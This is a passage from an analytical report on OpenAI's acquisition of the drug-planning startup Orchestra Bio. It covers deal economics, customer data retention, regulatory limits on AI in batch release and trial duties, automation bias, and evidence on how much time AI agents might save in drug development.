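That is about $16,500 per program over 250 working days. Even 3,000 programs, roughly the number of drugs in phase III in 2019, would bring in only about $50 million a year. Agents that also write long reports or compare many scenarios would use more, but OpenAI will probably want a subscription fee as well. It may also hope that companies that start with the planning tools will then use its models for everything else.

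### Undisclosed terms

EconoTimes reported that OpenAI disclosed neither the price nor a release date for the combined tools. Mills says OpenAI hopes AI can shorten drug development, but neither news story estimates how much time these tools would save. The stories also don't report what will happen to Orchestra's existing customers.

The customers' legal position depends partly on how OpenAI bought the company. If it bought Orchestra's shares, the contracts normally stay in force, because the supplier is still the same legal entity. Some contracts, however, let a customer leave, or require its consent, when the supplier changes owner. If OpenAI bought only the software and other assets, it would have to take over each contract, which often requires the customer's agreement.

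In either case, OpenAI could keep the old product running, move customers to Rosalind, or close it when their contracts end. Closing it would be awkward for a customer in the middle of a trial. The customer could easily copy the tasks and dates into a spreadsheet, but the copy may lose the dependencies between tasks, which are needed to trace the effects of a delay. A careful customer would ask for an export that includes the dependencies and the source of each date.

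Customers that prefer Claude may also lose the option of using it in Orchestra's existing product. Orchestra's January job advertisement mentioned Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, and OpenAI has little reason to keep supporting a competitor's model.

### What the price would mean for investors and staff

Orchestra had raised about $20 million. Venture capital investors usually hold preferred shares, which let them choose between getting their money back first and taking their percentage of the sale. If the investors owned 40% of Orchestra, they would do better with the percentage only when:

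0.4 × price > $20 million

price > $50 million

At a price of $15 million, investors would get everything, and the founder and staff would get nothing for their shares unless OpenAI or the investors made a separate arrangement. At $30 million, investors would get $20 million and everyone else would share $10 million. At the $60 million to $100 million reported for Torch, investors would get $24 million to $40 million, or 1.2 to 2 times what they put in. That would be a modest return for venture capital, where funds need a few large successes to cover their losses on many failures.

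The price of Coefficient is a poor guide to the price of Orchestra. At the same $44 million per employee, Orchestra's 20 people would have cost $880 million, which is hard to believe for a company that had raised $20 million and published no evidence of large sales. The timing is also a weak clue. US law generally requires companies to report purchases above roughly $130 million to the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. A deal that had already closed when OpenAI announced it could well have been below that limit, but OpenAI could also have signed a larger deal weeks earlier and waited to announce it.

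Andreessen Horowitz, one of Orchestra's early investors, has reportedly invested in OpenAI too. It would still have gained more from a higher price as a seller than it lost as an OpenAI shareholder. If it owned 15% of Orchestra and 1% of OpenAI, for example, each extra $10 million on the price would bring it $1.5 million and cost it about $100,000 through its OpenAI shares. Praise for the deal from any of Orchestra's investors is therefore weak evidence that the combined product will be good.

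After the sale, Rajendra and the staff no longer needed to raise money again within a year or so. They also had a much better way to reach large drug companies. OpenAI already works with Moderna and Novo Nordisk, and a manager at either company can more easily try another OpenAI product than approve an unknown supplier. Benchling, Microsoft and Smartsheet now face a much richer competitor in planning software for drug companies.

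### Reactions in the press

QbitAI treated Orchestra as somewhat unusual among medical AI companies because it neither designs new molecules nor predicts protein structures. 衡宇 concluded that OpenAI was extending its AI to how drug companies organize and carry out research. That conclusion seems right, given what Rosalind lacked before the deal.

The same article noted that Anthropic had published a new biology result at almost the same time. Claude had generated more than 300,000 protein designs in 64 hours to find ones that would bind to nerve toxins in scorpion venom, and experiments had confirmed 17. A laboratory would normally test only a small selection of so many designs, so these figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that AI can produce candidates far faster than anyone can develop them. If many companies end up with 17 promising molecules where they used to have one,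 they will need help choosing among them and planning the studies, which is a good reason to buy a company like Orchestra.

Mills saw the purchase as part of a shift in the AI race from building the best models to using them in different industries. OpenAI was doing both, at least in the life sciences, since it kept updating GPT-Rosalind after the deal.

### Orchestra, Coefficient and Torch compared

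| | Orchestra Bio | Coefficient Bio | Torch Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Product | planning software and agents for drug programs | AI models for biological research, still in development | app that combines a person's medical records |
| Age when sold | 4 years | about 8 months | 1 to 2 years |
| Reported price | undisclosed | more than $400 million in stock | about $60 million or $100 million |
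| What the buyer gained | a way to track and coordinate drug development | specialists in biology and AI | a way to organize records for ChatGPT Health |

Although Orchestra and Coefficient both worked on medicines, Orchestra's software is more like Torch's. Both products gather scattered records, Torch's about one person and Orchestra's about one drug program. With each purchase, OpenAI got software that gives a language model organized, up-to-date facts to work with.

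Anthropic paid much more for people who could build biology models. The difference may reflect what each company lacked when it made its purchase, since OpenAI already had its own specialized biology model by October.

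## Confidential data and decisions reserved for people

Drug companies closely guard the facts that Orchestra's software organizes. The bowel pill's plan shows when the trial will start, which supplier has just lost a batch, and how many months the company's money will last. A competitor could use it to decide whether to hurry its own trial. If the company's shares trade publicly, anyone who learned early of a seven-week delay could profit illegally by selling shares before the news came out.

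OpenAI also sells to competing drug companies and has said it might take a share of some drugs' revenue. Suppose it had a 1% share of one bowel drug with $1 billion in annual sales and ran the plan for a rival. If a seven-week delay to the rival protected all of the drug's sales during that time, OpenAI would gain about $1.3 million (7/52 of $10 million). It would lose far more if customers found out that it had caused the delay, so the realistic worries are carelessness, theft and curious employees, not deliberate sabotage.

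Drug companies already trust outsiders with confidential information. Large contract research organizations (CROs) and contract development and manufacturing organizations (CDMOs) routinely work for competing companies, under contracts that forbid sharing one client's information with another. But each contractor sees only part of a client's business. A CDMO makes the drug without seeing the company's finances, and the CRO running the trial may not know how the drug is made. Orchestra's software is useful because it puts all of this information in one place, which also means a leak would expose more.

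### What OpenAI promises its business customers

OpenAI tells business customers that they own their inputs and outputs, and that it does not train its models on either by default. If it trained on this data, a model could learn one company's manufacturing problems and repeat them to another. Customers can opt in to sharing, so a careful company would check who can change that setting. If OpenAI adapts a model for one customer, no other customer can use it.

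How long OpenAI keeps the data depends on the product. Companies with ChatGPT Enterprise set the period themselves. When a customer's own programs use the models through the API, OpenAI normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Approved customers can get zero data retention instead. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company then keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request, and its staff cannot read them.

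Zero retention suits a single question better than an agent that follows a drug program for years. Several API features that such an agent might use are not eligible:

| Job | API feature | Zero retention available? |
|---|---|---|
| Read one message from the CDMO | single request to a model | yes |
| Remember earlier exchanges | conversations | no, kept until the customer deletes them |
| Keep reports and contracts | files | no, kept until deleted |
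| Search documents by meaning | vector stores | no, kept until deleted |
| Run an agent on OpenAI's systems | agents | no, kept until deleted |

A customer could avoid most of this storage by keeping the plan in its own database and sending the model only the few lines it needs for each request. OpenAI could build the combined product this way, but a version that stores everything in ChatGPT would be easier to set up. A buyer should ask which version it is getting, because a promise of zero retention for model requests doesn't cover where the plan is stored. OpenAI's promises also cover only its own systems, so if the agent sends data to another company's service, that company's policy applies.

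OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. It may then keep only encrypted logs, which nobody reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can also keep content that its automated classifiers flag and let staff read it. Customers can choose retention settings for each project, so a company whose virus research might set off the classifiers has good reason to put that research in a separate project from its production schedule.

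OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict between privacy and safety with a system called Private Safety Processing. It looks for signs of misuse across many requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. The consultancy Convective reports in its guide *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that OpenAI began introducing the system on September 22. The system writes encrypted copies of some requests to the customer's own cloud storage, and the customer must keep them for 30 days. A drug company that believes it has no record of its agent's conversations may therefore have one, which could matter in a lawsuit.

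### Records that Orchestra already had

OpenAI's January privacy commitments apply to a list of products that does not include Orchestra's software, which OpenAI did not yet own. They therefore do not settle what happens to the plans, meeting transcripts and financial records that customers gave Orchestra before the sale. The place to start is the customers' contracts with Orchestra. A contract might, for example, let the supplier use data to "improve its services." That wording allowed little in practice when the supplier had 20 employees and no models of its own, but it could allow much more under OpenAI's ownership.

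Some of the information also belongs to other companies. A transcript of a meeting about the failed batch may include the CDMO's description of its equipment, which the drug company promised to keep confidential. The drug company may need the CDMO's permission to move the transcript to a new supplier.

A customer could reasonably ask OpenAI to agree in writing:

- not to train on records from before the sale, including copies with the names removed
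- to name the groups of employees who can open a customer's plan
- to keep those employees away from any work in which OpenAI has a share of a drug's revenue
- to delete the old copies, including backups, by a fixed date after moving the data

A company that finds no AI supplier's promise good enough can run an open model, which anyone can download, on computers it controls. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports growing interest in this among companies that want guaranteed control of their data. With this setup, the AI supplier cannot leak the plan. But a biotech with thirty employees would have to secure and maintain the system itself, and might do it worse than OpenAI.

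### Who has to approve a batch

Even if the plan stays secret, an agent can't make every decision in it. US manufacturing rules require a drug maker to have a quality control unit, a person or group with the authority to approve or reject each batch. The unit must review the production and test records before release. It must also approve or reject products that a contractor makes for the company, so hiring a CDMO does not remove this duty. The FDA exempts most phase I material from these rules, but they cover the bowel pill's phase II tablets.

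If a batch fails, the company must investigate thoroughly and extend the investigation to other batches that the same problem may have affected. This matters for the reserve batch. If the CDMO made it with the same recipe, the quality unit may not be willing to release it until the investigation has cleared it. Testing and investigation can run at the same time, so:

arrival of the reserve = 8 + (the longer of 4 weeks of testing and the investigation) + 2

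If the investigation took five weeks, the reserve would reach the hospitals in week 15, before the site contracts are ready in week 18. If it takes more than eight weeks, the trial starts late. An agent that tells the manager the reserve causes no delay, without mentioning the investigation, is giving a date that depends on a decision the quality unit has not made.

In the European Union, an individual called the Qualified Person certifies that each batch of medicine meets the legal requirements. This person must have a relevant university education and practical experience. For trial medicines, the company responsible for the trial, known as the sponsor, then separately releases the certified batch for use. The Qualified Person can rely on other people's work, including tests at a factory abroad, but cannot delegate the certification to them. National authorities can suspend a Qualified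 Person who neglects these duties. One reason to require a named person is that suspending a software agent would have little effect on anyone's behavior.

### The sponsor's duties during a trial

Under US rules, the sponsor must choose qualified investigators (the doctors who run the trial at each site), monitor the trial, and tell the FDA and the investigators about important new risks. It has seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused. If the sponsor decides that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to patients, it has five working days to stop the trials that present the risk.

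A drug company that sponsors a trial can transfer duties to a contract research organization (CRO), but only in writing, and it keeps any duty the agreement does not describe. The CRO answers to the FDA for the duties it accepts. OpenAI does not take on such duties by selling software to the drug company. Unless OpenAI agrees to act as a CRO, which seems unlikely, the drug company answers to the FDA for a safety report that its AI agent failed to send. It might recover some of the cost from OpenAI if their contract allows it.

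Decisions about a patient's care belong to doctors. If the reserve runs out, an agent can report which patients have four days of tablets left, but the investigator has to decide whether a patient should switch to another treatment. The patient can leave the trial at any time.

### How regulators treat AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, covers AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery. It also excludes operational uses, such as managing internal workflows, allocating resources and drafting applications, if they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

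For uses the draft covers, it recommends that the company define the question and the model's exact role, then judge the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. The company would then plan tests in proportion to the risk, run them, record the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that role. In one of the FDA's examples, a model is used to determine which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation because of a possible life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because the choice depends on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone.

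Most of what Orchestra's agents do looks operational, but the exception depends on the consequences rather than on the type of software. A mistake about when the lawyers will finish a contract can't hurt a patient, whereas treatment would be interrupted if an agent wrongly predicted that the reserve would last until the remake arrives. The same agent might make both predictions in one message, so a company would do well to classify each output separately instead of calling the whole product operational.

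The European Commission's draft Annex 22 to the EU's GMP rules, published for comment in July 2025, is stricter about language models. In "critical" manufacturing uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. It says generative AI and large language models should not be used for these purposes. In other GMP work, a company may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

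A record for one batch can run to hundreds of pages, and a language model may well notice a wrong temperature on page 212 that a tired reviewer misses. The draft seems to allow a model as an extra reader if a person still does the full review, since the model could then only add warnings. It would not allow the company to save time by reviewing only the pages the model flagged. This restriction is probably right for now, because nothing would show that the model had missed a page, but it gives up much of the time saving that makes the tool attractive.

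Both documents were drafts, and later versions may differ. FDA guidance does not bind companies even when final, although ignoring it is risky for a company that needs the agency's approval. The duties of the quality unit, the Qualified Person and the sponsor do not depend on either draft.

### Dividing up the failed-batch work

A third kind of work falls between an agent's informal notes and a person's decision, and it needs validated software. A company validates software by testing it for its intended use and keeping the evidence. US rules on electronic records also call for an audit trail that shows who changed an entry and when. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual, whose identity the company has verified, so an agent can prepare a release form but can't sign it.

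A sensible division for the bowel pill would be:

| Task | Who or what should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure in a message and alert the manager | agent | a false alarm costs only a few minutes |
| Recalculate dates and draft responses | agent with a scheduler | changes nothing outside the plan |
| Ask the CDMO about free production slots | agent | a question does not commit the company |
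| Record production steps and test results | validated software | the quality unit relies on these records |
| Track bottles and expiry dates at each hospital | validated software | an error could leave patients without usable tablets |
| Decide why the batch failed and whether the reserve is affected | quality unit | the investigation determines what is safe to use |
| Release the reserve or the remake | quality unit in the US; Qualified Person, then sponsor, in the EU | required by law |
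| Start with the reserve, slow enrollment or wait | sponsor's managers and doctors | trades time and money against risk to patients |

An agent can read the validated records freely, but letting it change them allows errors in a scheduling tool to affect the supply of medicine. For example, it could copy a wrong expiry date from an email into the hospital supply system. The simplest safeguard is to give the agent read-only access to the systems that hold these records.

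### Whether approval means anything

Reserving the decisions in the last rows of the table for people protects patients only if those people make the decisions themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how students treated automated advice during a simulated flying task that required watching several gauges. Some students had a computer aid that pointed out important events. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events, while those with it noticed only 59% of the events it missed. When the gauges showed that the aid's recommendation was wrong, students still followed it about 65% of the time.

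Professionals usually do better than students in a simulator, who have little to lose, but wrong advice still misleads them. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed the research, much of it medical, in *Automation bias* (2012), and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group graded 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group graded 80% and 20% correctly.

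In all these experiments, the person could see the correct answer. A program manager choosing between responses to a failed batch has a harder job, because the best response may not be on the screen. An experiment in *Fault trees* (1978) comes closer to this. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People with the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems." Others saw a diagram without several of the main causes, so their figure for "other" should have been about 47%, but they put it at 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

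A manager is in much the same position if an agent leaves slower enrollment out of its list of responses. Still, an agent's incomplete list can be better than one made by a busy person.

This problem affects releasing a batch less than choosing a plan. The quality unit compares test results with limits the company set in advance, and gets those results from validated records rather than from the agent. It doesn't need to know which option the agent preferred. But if an agent reminds the quality unit every morning that the trial is waiting, someone may feel pressured to close the investigation too soon. A company could let the agent ask for an expected date but forbid it to argue for an earlier one.

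For planning decisions, a company can at least check whether approval has become automatic. Suppose an agent's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time, independently of one another. The chance that 100 in a row are all correct is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006, or 0.6%

A manager who has approved 100 recommendations in a row without a change has therefore almost certainly approved a mistake. If the agent is wrong only once in a thousand, the same record is unremarkable, so the company needs its own estimate of the error rate, which it can get by having someone examine a random sample of past recommendations in detail.

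Asking the agent to explain itself may not help much. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Making people think before they see the answer works better. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), such as having participants decide for themselves before seeing the system's suggestion. Participants relied less on wrong advice than when they received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked these approaches less.

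For the failed batch, the manager could spend ten minutes listing possible responses with someone from the clinical team before opening the agent's list. Doing this for every late email would waste the time the agent is supposed to save, but it is worth doing when a choice could interrupt patients' treatment or move the start of the trial by weeks. A scheduler can identify many of those cases automatically.

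## Evidence on how much time agents could save

OpenAI hopes that its tools will bring treatments to patients sooner. How much time they could save depends first on how much of the 10 to 15 years is avoidable waiting. A phase III trial that follows each patient for a year can't finish in less than a year, however good the software is. *TxBench-PP* (2026), which introduces a test of AI agents on preclinical drug data, notes that nature limits the speed of experiments, but that making decisions and reaching agreement often take up much of a program's time too.

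### Waiting between trials

Gaps between trials are the easiest kind of waiting to measure because they have start and end dates. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports a study by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD), a university research group. The study covered drugs approved between 2008 and 2018, excluding those that had an expedited review. In 82% of programs, there was a gap between phase II and phase III, averaging 17 months. In the other 18%, phase III began before phase II had finished. The average gap rose from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 months in the second.

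IQVIA adds up all the gaps in a program. Its total for 2024 was 17 months, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months in 2022, Business Wire reported. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025. That makes about 20 months, a sixth of the ten years clinical development took that year.

FDA commissioner Marty Makary gave a far higher figure in April. He said that 45% of the time between phase I and the application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and other administration, according to Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026). The three trial phases took an average of 9.2 years in the 2011–2020 data, so 45% would be more than four years. Makary may have included waiting inside the trials, such as the time spent checking data after the last patient's visit. Without a breakdown of his figure, IQVIA's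 20 months is a safer starting point.

Tufts CSDD also asked drug company executives what causes the gaps. They blamed long exchanges with regulators, information that reached decision-makers late and incomplete, trouble getting colleagues to agree, and failure to anticipate later needs such as manufacturing. One company estimated that it spent four to five months settling the phase III plan with regulators.

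An agent could probably help most by anticipating later needs. Phase III of the bowel pill should use the same tablet that the company plans to sell, and scaling up production of a complicated product can take months or years. Planning software could show during phase II that this work needs to start. But the company may have decided to wait for the phase II results before paying for a larger production line. The gap in the schedule looks the same whether the company forgot about the tablets or chose to wait, so it is hard to say how much of it is avoidable.

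### Waiting for hospitals and patients

Before a trial can enroll anyone, the company has to find hospitals, agree budgets and contracts, and get ethical approval. Tufts CSDD's *First Comprehensive Clinical Site Initiation Benchmark* (2018) put this at 31.4 weeks on average, a month longer than ten years earlier. Some of this work happens during the gaps between trials, so adding the 31.4 weeks to the length of those gaps would count some weeks twice.

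Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* gives newer median figures from eight drug companies for large cancer trials between 2020 and 2025.

| Step | United States | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Final trial plan to first open hospital | 124 days | 308 days |
| First open hospital to 75% of planned hospitals | 309 days | 34 to 126 days |
| Time to enroll the first patient | 93 days | 43 to 60 days |

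The companies said the main causes of delay in the United States were long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and overstretched hospitals. An agent could answer a hospital's budget question within minutes instead of days, but it can't make an ethics committee meet more often. To reduce delays, Friends of Cancer Research mostly suggests changes in procedure, such as using standard contracts, centralizing ethics reviews, and running a hospital's reviews at the same time.

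Recruiting patients takes longer still. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive, reports that enrollment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. Agents may find suitable patients faster by searching medical records, but that is a different task from keeping a plan up to date, and recruitment still depends on enough patients being eligible and agreeing to take part.

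*Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024), which compares Tufts CSDD data from 2012, 2019 and 2023, found that most studies enrolled more patients than planned and that timelines were shorter than expected. Long start-up times are not always a sign of a problem, because companies may have planned for them.

### What a day is worth

People who sell software to drug companies often say that a day's delay costs $4 million in lost sales. Getz (2024), in *How Much Does a Day of Delay in a Clinical Trial Really Cost?*, traced this to estimates from 1993, based on a best-selling drug of that era. Getz's team at Tufts CSDD estimated the loss at about $500,000 a day, using the sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000. Running the trial costs about another $40,000 a day (about $56,000 in phase III and $24,000 in phase II).

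The team's white paper, *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025), also used 645 drugs but gives a different sales figure of $800,000 a day. The two versions may have treated older drugs differently. Both figures are a small fraction of $4 million.

Both figures are for drugs that reach the market. About one in five drugs that enter phase II does so, on the Congressional Budget Office's numbers, so for the bowel pill a seven-week delay to phase II would cost on average:

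49 days × $500,000 × 0.2 = $4.9 million in sales

These are sales rather than profits, and they would come years later. But by this calculation a day saved is worth $100,000, while an agent's tokens might cost about $16,500 a year. An agent could therefore be worth buying for a drug company even if it brought the drug to patients only a day or two earlier, so strong sales of such software would not show that patients benefit much.

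### A limit on the saving

A simple formula gives a rough upper limit on the time that agents could save through better coordination:

time saved = total time × share lost to poor coordination × fraction of that loss agents remove

Suppose a program takes 12 years, poor coordination accounts for 15% of that, and agents remove a third of the loss. These are invented values, and they give:

144 months × 0.15 × 1/3 = 7.2 months

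| Assumptions | Share lost | Fraction removed | Saving over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 15% | one third | 7 months |
| Most waiting is necessary | 5% | one third | 2 months |
| Agents prevent few delays | 15% | one tenth | 2 months |
| Agents prevent every such delay | 15% | all | 22 months |
| All of Makary's "dead time" is poor coordination | 35% | one third | 17 months |

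Halving any input halves the saving. The total time is fairly well known, but the other two inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three or more. IQVIA's figure of 20 months between trials is about 14% of 12 years, close to the invented 15%, but using it would assume that all the time between trials was avoidable. If half of that time was necessary and agents removed a third of the rest, they would save a little over three months.

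The actual time saved would usually be less than the formula gives, because removing a delay shortens a project only if the delay is on the critical path. People also need time to check the agents' work, which can cause new delays.

A large time saving on one task can therefore be small for the whole program. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* describes a company that used AI to draft a clinical study report, the document of several hundred pages that sets out a trial's results. The first draft took three days instead of three weeks. McKinsey says AI can cut the time for the complete report from 8–14 weeks to 5–8, which saves three to six weeks, or less than 1% of a 12-year program.

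Faster coordination would not raise the success rate either. If every program finished seven months sooner, about ten of every 100 drugs entering trials would still be approved. Staff could move to the next program sooner, but the same budget would not fund many more trials, because better planning does little to reduce the cost per patient.

Trials delayed by more than 150 days are 41% more likely to end early, according to an analysis cited by the consultancy Bain. The delay may not be the cause, however. A drug with disappointing early results may struggle to attract patients, which delays the trial, and then lose its funding, which ends it. In that case, preventing the delay would not save the drug.

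### How the fastest drugs got through

Some drugs have reached approval much more than seven months faster than usual. *Accelerating Drug Development*, an IQVIA paper by Smith, Hart and colleagues, covers drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024. The median time from the start of phase I to approval was about eight years. Lumakras, Amgen's drug for lung cancers with the KRAS G12C mutation, took about 2.8 years.

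Amgen extended its phase I trial of Lumakras directly into a larger phase II trial once the drug showed early signs of working. The FDA then approved it because tumors shrank in about 36% of patients, though Amgen had to run further trials afterward. Good planning helped, but most of the time saved came from not having to complete a phase III trial before approval. Other fast programs had similar advantages, such as a rare disease, a very effective drug, or a company willing to build production capacity before seeing trial results.

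The bowel pill would probably not have these advantages. Drugs for immune diseases took a median of 9.2 years, and the fastest tenth took up to 6.2 years. The IQVIA paper covers only approved drugs, so it leaves out companies that took the same risks and lost their money.

### The Virtual Biotech

*The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford, provides a striking example of how quickly agents can do drug research. It describes a system of AI agents organized like the staff of a research company. A "chief scientific officer" agent divides each question among agents that specialize in areas such as genetics, chemistry and clinical data, then combines their answers.

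In one project, the researchers used agents to study which kinds of drug target lead to successful trials. The agents analyzed outcomes from 55,984 clinical trials, each reading a small portion of the material. Reportedly, 37,075 agents finished in about six hours, compared with an estimated 76.6 days for one agent, and they agreed with human reviewers on 89.7% of primary endpoints (the main result each trial measures).

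These figures imply about three minutes of work per agent. The job went about 300 times faster than it would have with a single agent, so roughly 300 must have been working at any moment. They could work at the same time because none needed another's answer. For example, one agent could read about an asthma trial while another read about a cancer trial.

Most of the work in a drug program has a fixed order, such as making, testing and then shipping the tablets. An agent may save two days by reading the CDMO's email immediately instead of two days later, but 300 agents reading the same email would save no more time than one.

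A single mistake can also do more damage in a program, where one wrong delivery date can spoil every later step. In a study of tens of thousands of trials, one misread record has almost no effect on the average, although errors that all lean the same way could still mislead. According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, an agent with lasting responsibility has to keep track of unfinished obligations, respond to other people and later events, and check earlier results against the current state of the work. The trial-reading agents had to do almost none of this, since each could stop after its own records.

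The study's scientific findings may be more valuable than its speed. Drugs aimed at genes active mainly in particular cell types were 48% more likely to reach the market. If a typical drug entering trials has a 10% chance, that would raise it to about 15%, which would help patients far more than saving seven months. But this is a correlation in past trials, and companies may have chosen such targets for diseases that were easier to treat anyway.

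The researchers also gave the agents a discontinued trial in ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The agents suggested why the drug might have failed and proposed selecting patients by a biological marker. Testing these ideas would require a new trial, which the agents would do little to shorten.

### Tests on long projects

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how well an agent could manage a program, because new information keeps arriving and the agent has to build on its own earlier work. It recreates 11 professional projects from real documents, including one about processing reports of drug side effects, and each project has between 6 and 21 subtasks. Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven systems tested, scoring 65 out of 100 for the final set of documents and reaching the 90-point standard on half of the subtasks.

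Every system scored lower on the final documents than on its individual subtasks, by 11 to 19 points. In one financial project, an agent recorded a client's correction to a payment in its change notes but left the old amount in the schedule, where later calculations still used it. In a drug program, the same mistake would be noting that the tablets will be three weeks late without changing their date in the plan. Keeping the dates in a scheduler would help with the calculations, but only if the agent entered the correction.

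The agents could also recover from mistakes. In an investigation of financial records, Claude failed to submit a required workbook, noticed during the next subtask, and rebuilt all 3,327 rows. It got the highest final score on that project.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 130 tasks in healthcare and finance that would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours on average. The requests were short, and the folders provided contained irrelevant and outdated files, as they often do at work. An attempt passed only if it met all of the task's criteria, typically around 50. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 24.7% of the time in healthcare and 23.9% in finance.

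Requiring perfection makes these scores look worse than the work was. If an agent has a 97% chance of meeting each of 48 criteria, independently, its chance of meeting them all is:

0.97⁴⁸ = 0.23, or 23%

When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met 90% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% of the time in healthcare and 58.3% in finance. Whether meeting 90% of them is enough depends on which ones the agent missed. A manager can easily add a missing heading, but one healthcare task required the agent to notice that a patient about to go home might have a torn artery.

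Longer work is harder in other tests too. In *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), five models carried out business tasks of increasing length. The share of goals they completed fell from 90.4% on the shortest tasks to 46.8% on the longest, and they often gave a final answer with much of the work undone, although they could still use their tools. A drug program lasts far longer than any of these tests. But an agent that only has to compare each new message with a stored plan does many short tasks instead of one long one, so its results could be closer to the higher figure.

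Most research on AI in project management concerns software teams. *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) cites earlier work in which machine learning forecast schedules more accurately than people and automation reduced planning time. It also notes a lack of research on whether the teams then did the work any better. In a small study, *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026), managers said language models had made deadlines and rework harder to predict. Software teams can often correct a bad plan within days, but a drug company that books the wrong production slot may wait weeks for another.

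### Results from drug companies

IQVIA compared drug programs at small companies that used AI with programs at similar companies that did not, which is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in drug development. In the latest three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in phase I, well above the rate for the others. Phase II success rates were about the same in both groups, and too few drugs had finished phase III to compare.

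The companies decided for themselves whether to use AI, so those that did may also have had more money or chosen easier diseases. The group was small, and most of its programs had used AI to design the molecule. IQVIA saw an effect on success rates but none on overall speed. BioSpace, citing the investment data firm PitchBook, reports in *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* that AI is also speeding up trials. IQVIA's more cautious conclusion is easier to trust because it fits the longer timelines IQVIA measured across the industry.

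Most other results are closer to customer testimonials. McKinsey doesn't name the company with the three-day draft. It estimates that faster reports are worth $15 million to $30 million per drug, which comes to about $700,000 for each day saved. That is more than the $500,000 in daily sales, before costs, that Getz found for an average drug. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025), written by people affiliated with the startup Kiin Bio, describes how the startup's agents made months of work on a lung disease more efficient, but no second team did the same work without agents.

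Published successes are also unrepresentative, because companies seldom publicize the AI pilots they don't adopt. In a survey Bain conducted with the investor Bessemer and Amazon's cloud business, only 28% of AI pilots at drug companies and their suppliers went on to regular use.

The FDA has begun testing a more direct way to reduce waiting. In two trials, one by AstraZeneca and one by Amgen, it receives safety and effectiveness signals while the trial is running, instead of waiting for the company to collect, analyze and submit the data. Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer, said there was an opportunity to cut trial time by as much as 20% to 40%. So far the agency has confirmed that it can receive the signals, but not how much time this saves.

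### The case for years and the case for weeks

An optimist can point out that agents can cheaply do much of the work between trials, because it consists of reading, writing and getting answers from people. While phase II of the bowel pill is running, agents could draft a phase III plan, questions for the FDA and hospital contracts for each of several possible results. The company would throw most of the drafts away. Paying people to write them would be wasteful for a drug that will probably fail, but agents could make them affordable. If this halved the gaps, which IQVIA puts at 20 months, it would save ten months, and faster regulators could save more.

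Agents are also improving quickly, so conclusions based on this year's scores could soon be out of date. Claude Opus 5 passed 8.4% of the healthcare attempts in *DAYJOB*, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed almost three times as many.

A skeptic could argue that drug companies have not become faster despite decades of improving software. Trial start-up grew a month longer in the decade before 2018, and the gap between phases II and III nearly doubled, even though companies had email and shared databases. Companies used some of the new capacity to collect more data. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a typical phase II trial produced 2.2 million data points by about 2020, almost six times as many as ten years earlier. If agents make documents easier to write, companies may write longer ones and regulators may ask more questions.

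The evidence so far favors the skeptic, though earlier software could not read a supplier's email and work out which task it affected. Agents could plausibly save a few months at a company whose plans are scattered and often out of date, and perhaps only weeks at one that already coordinates well. Saving years would probably require companies to take more financial risk or regulators to accept less evidence before approval.

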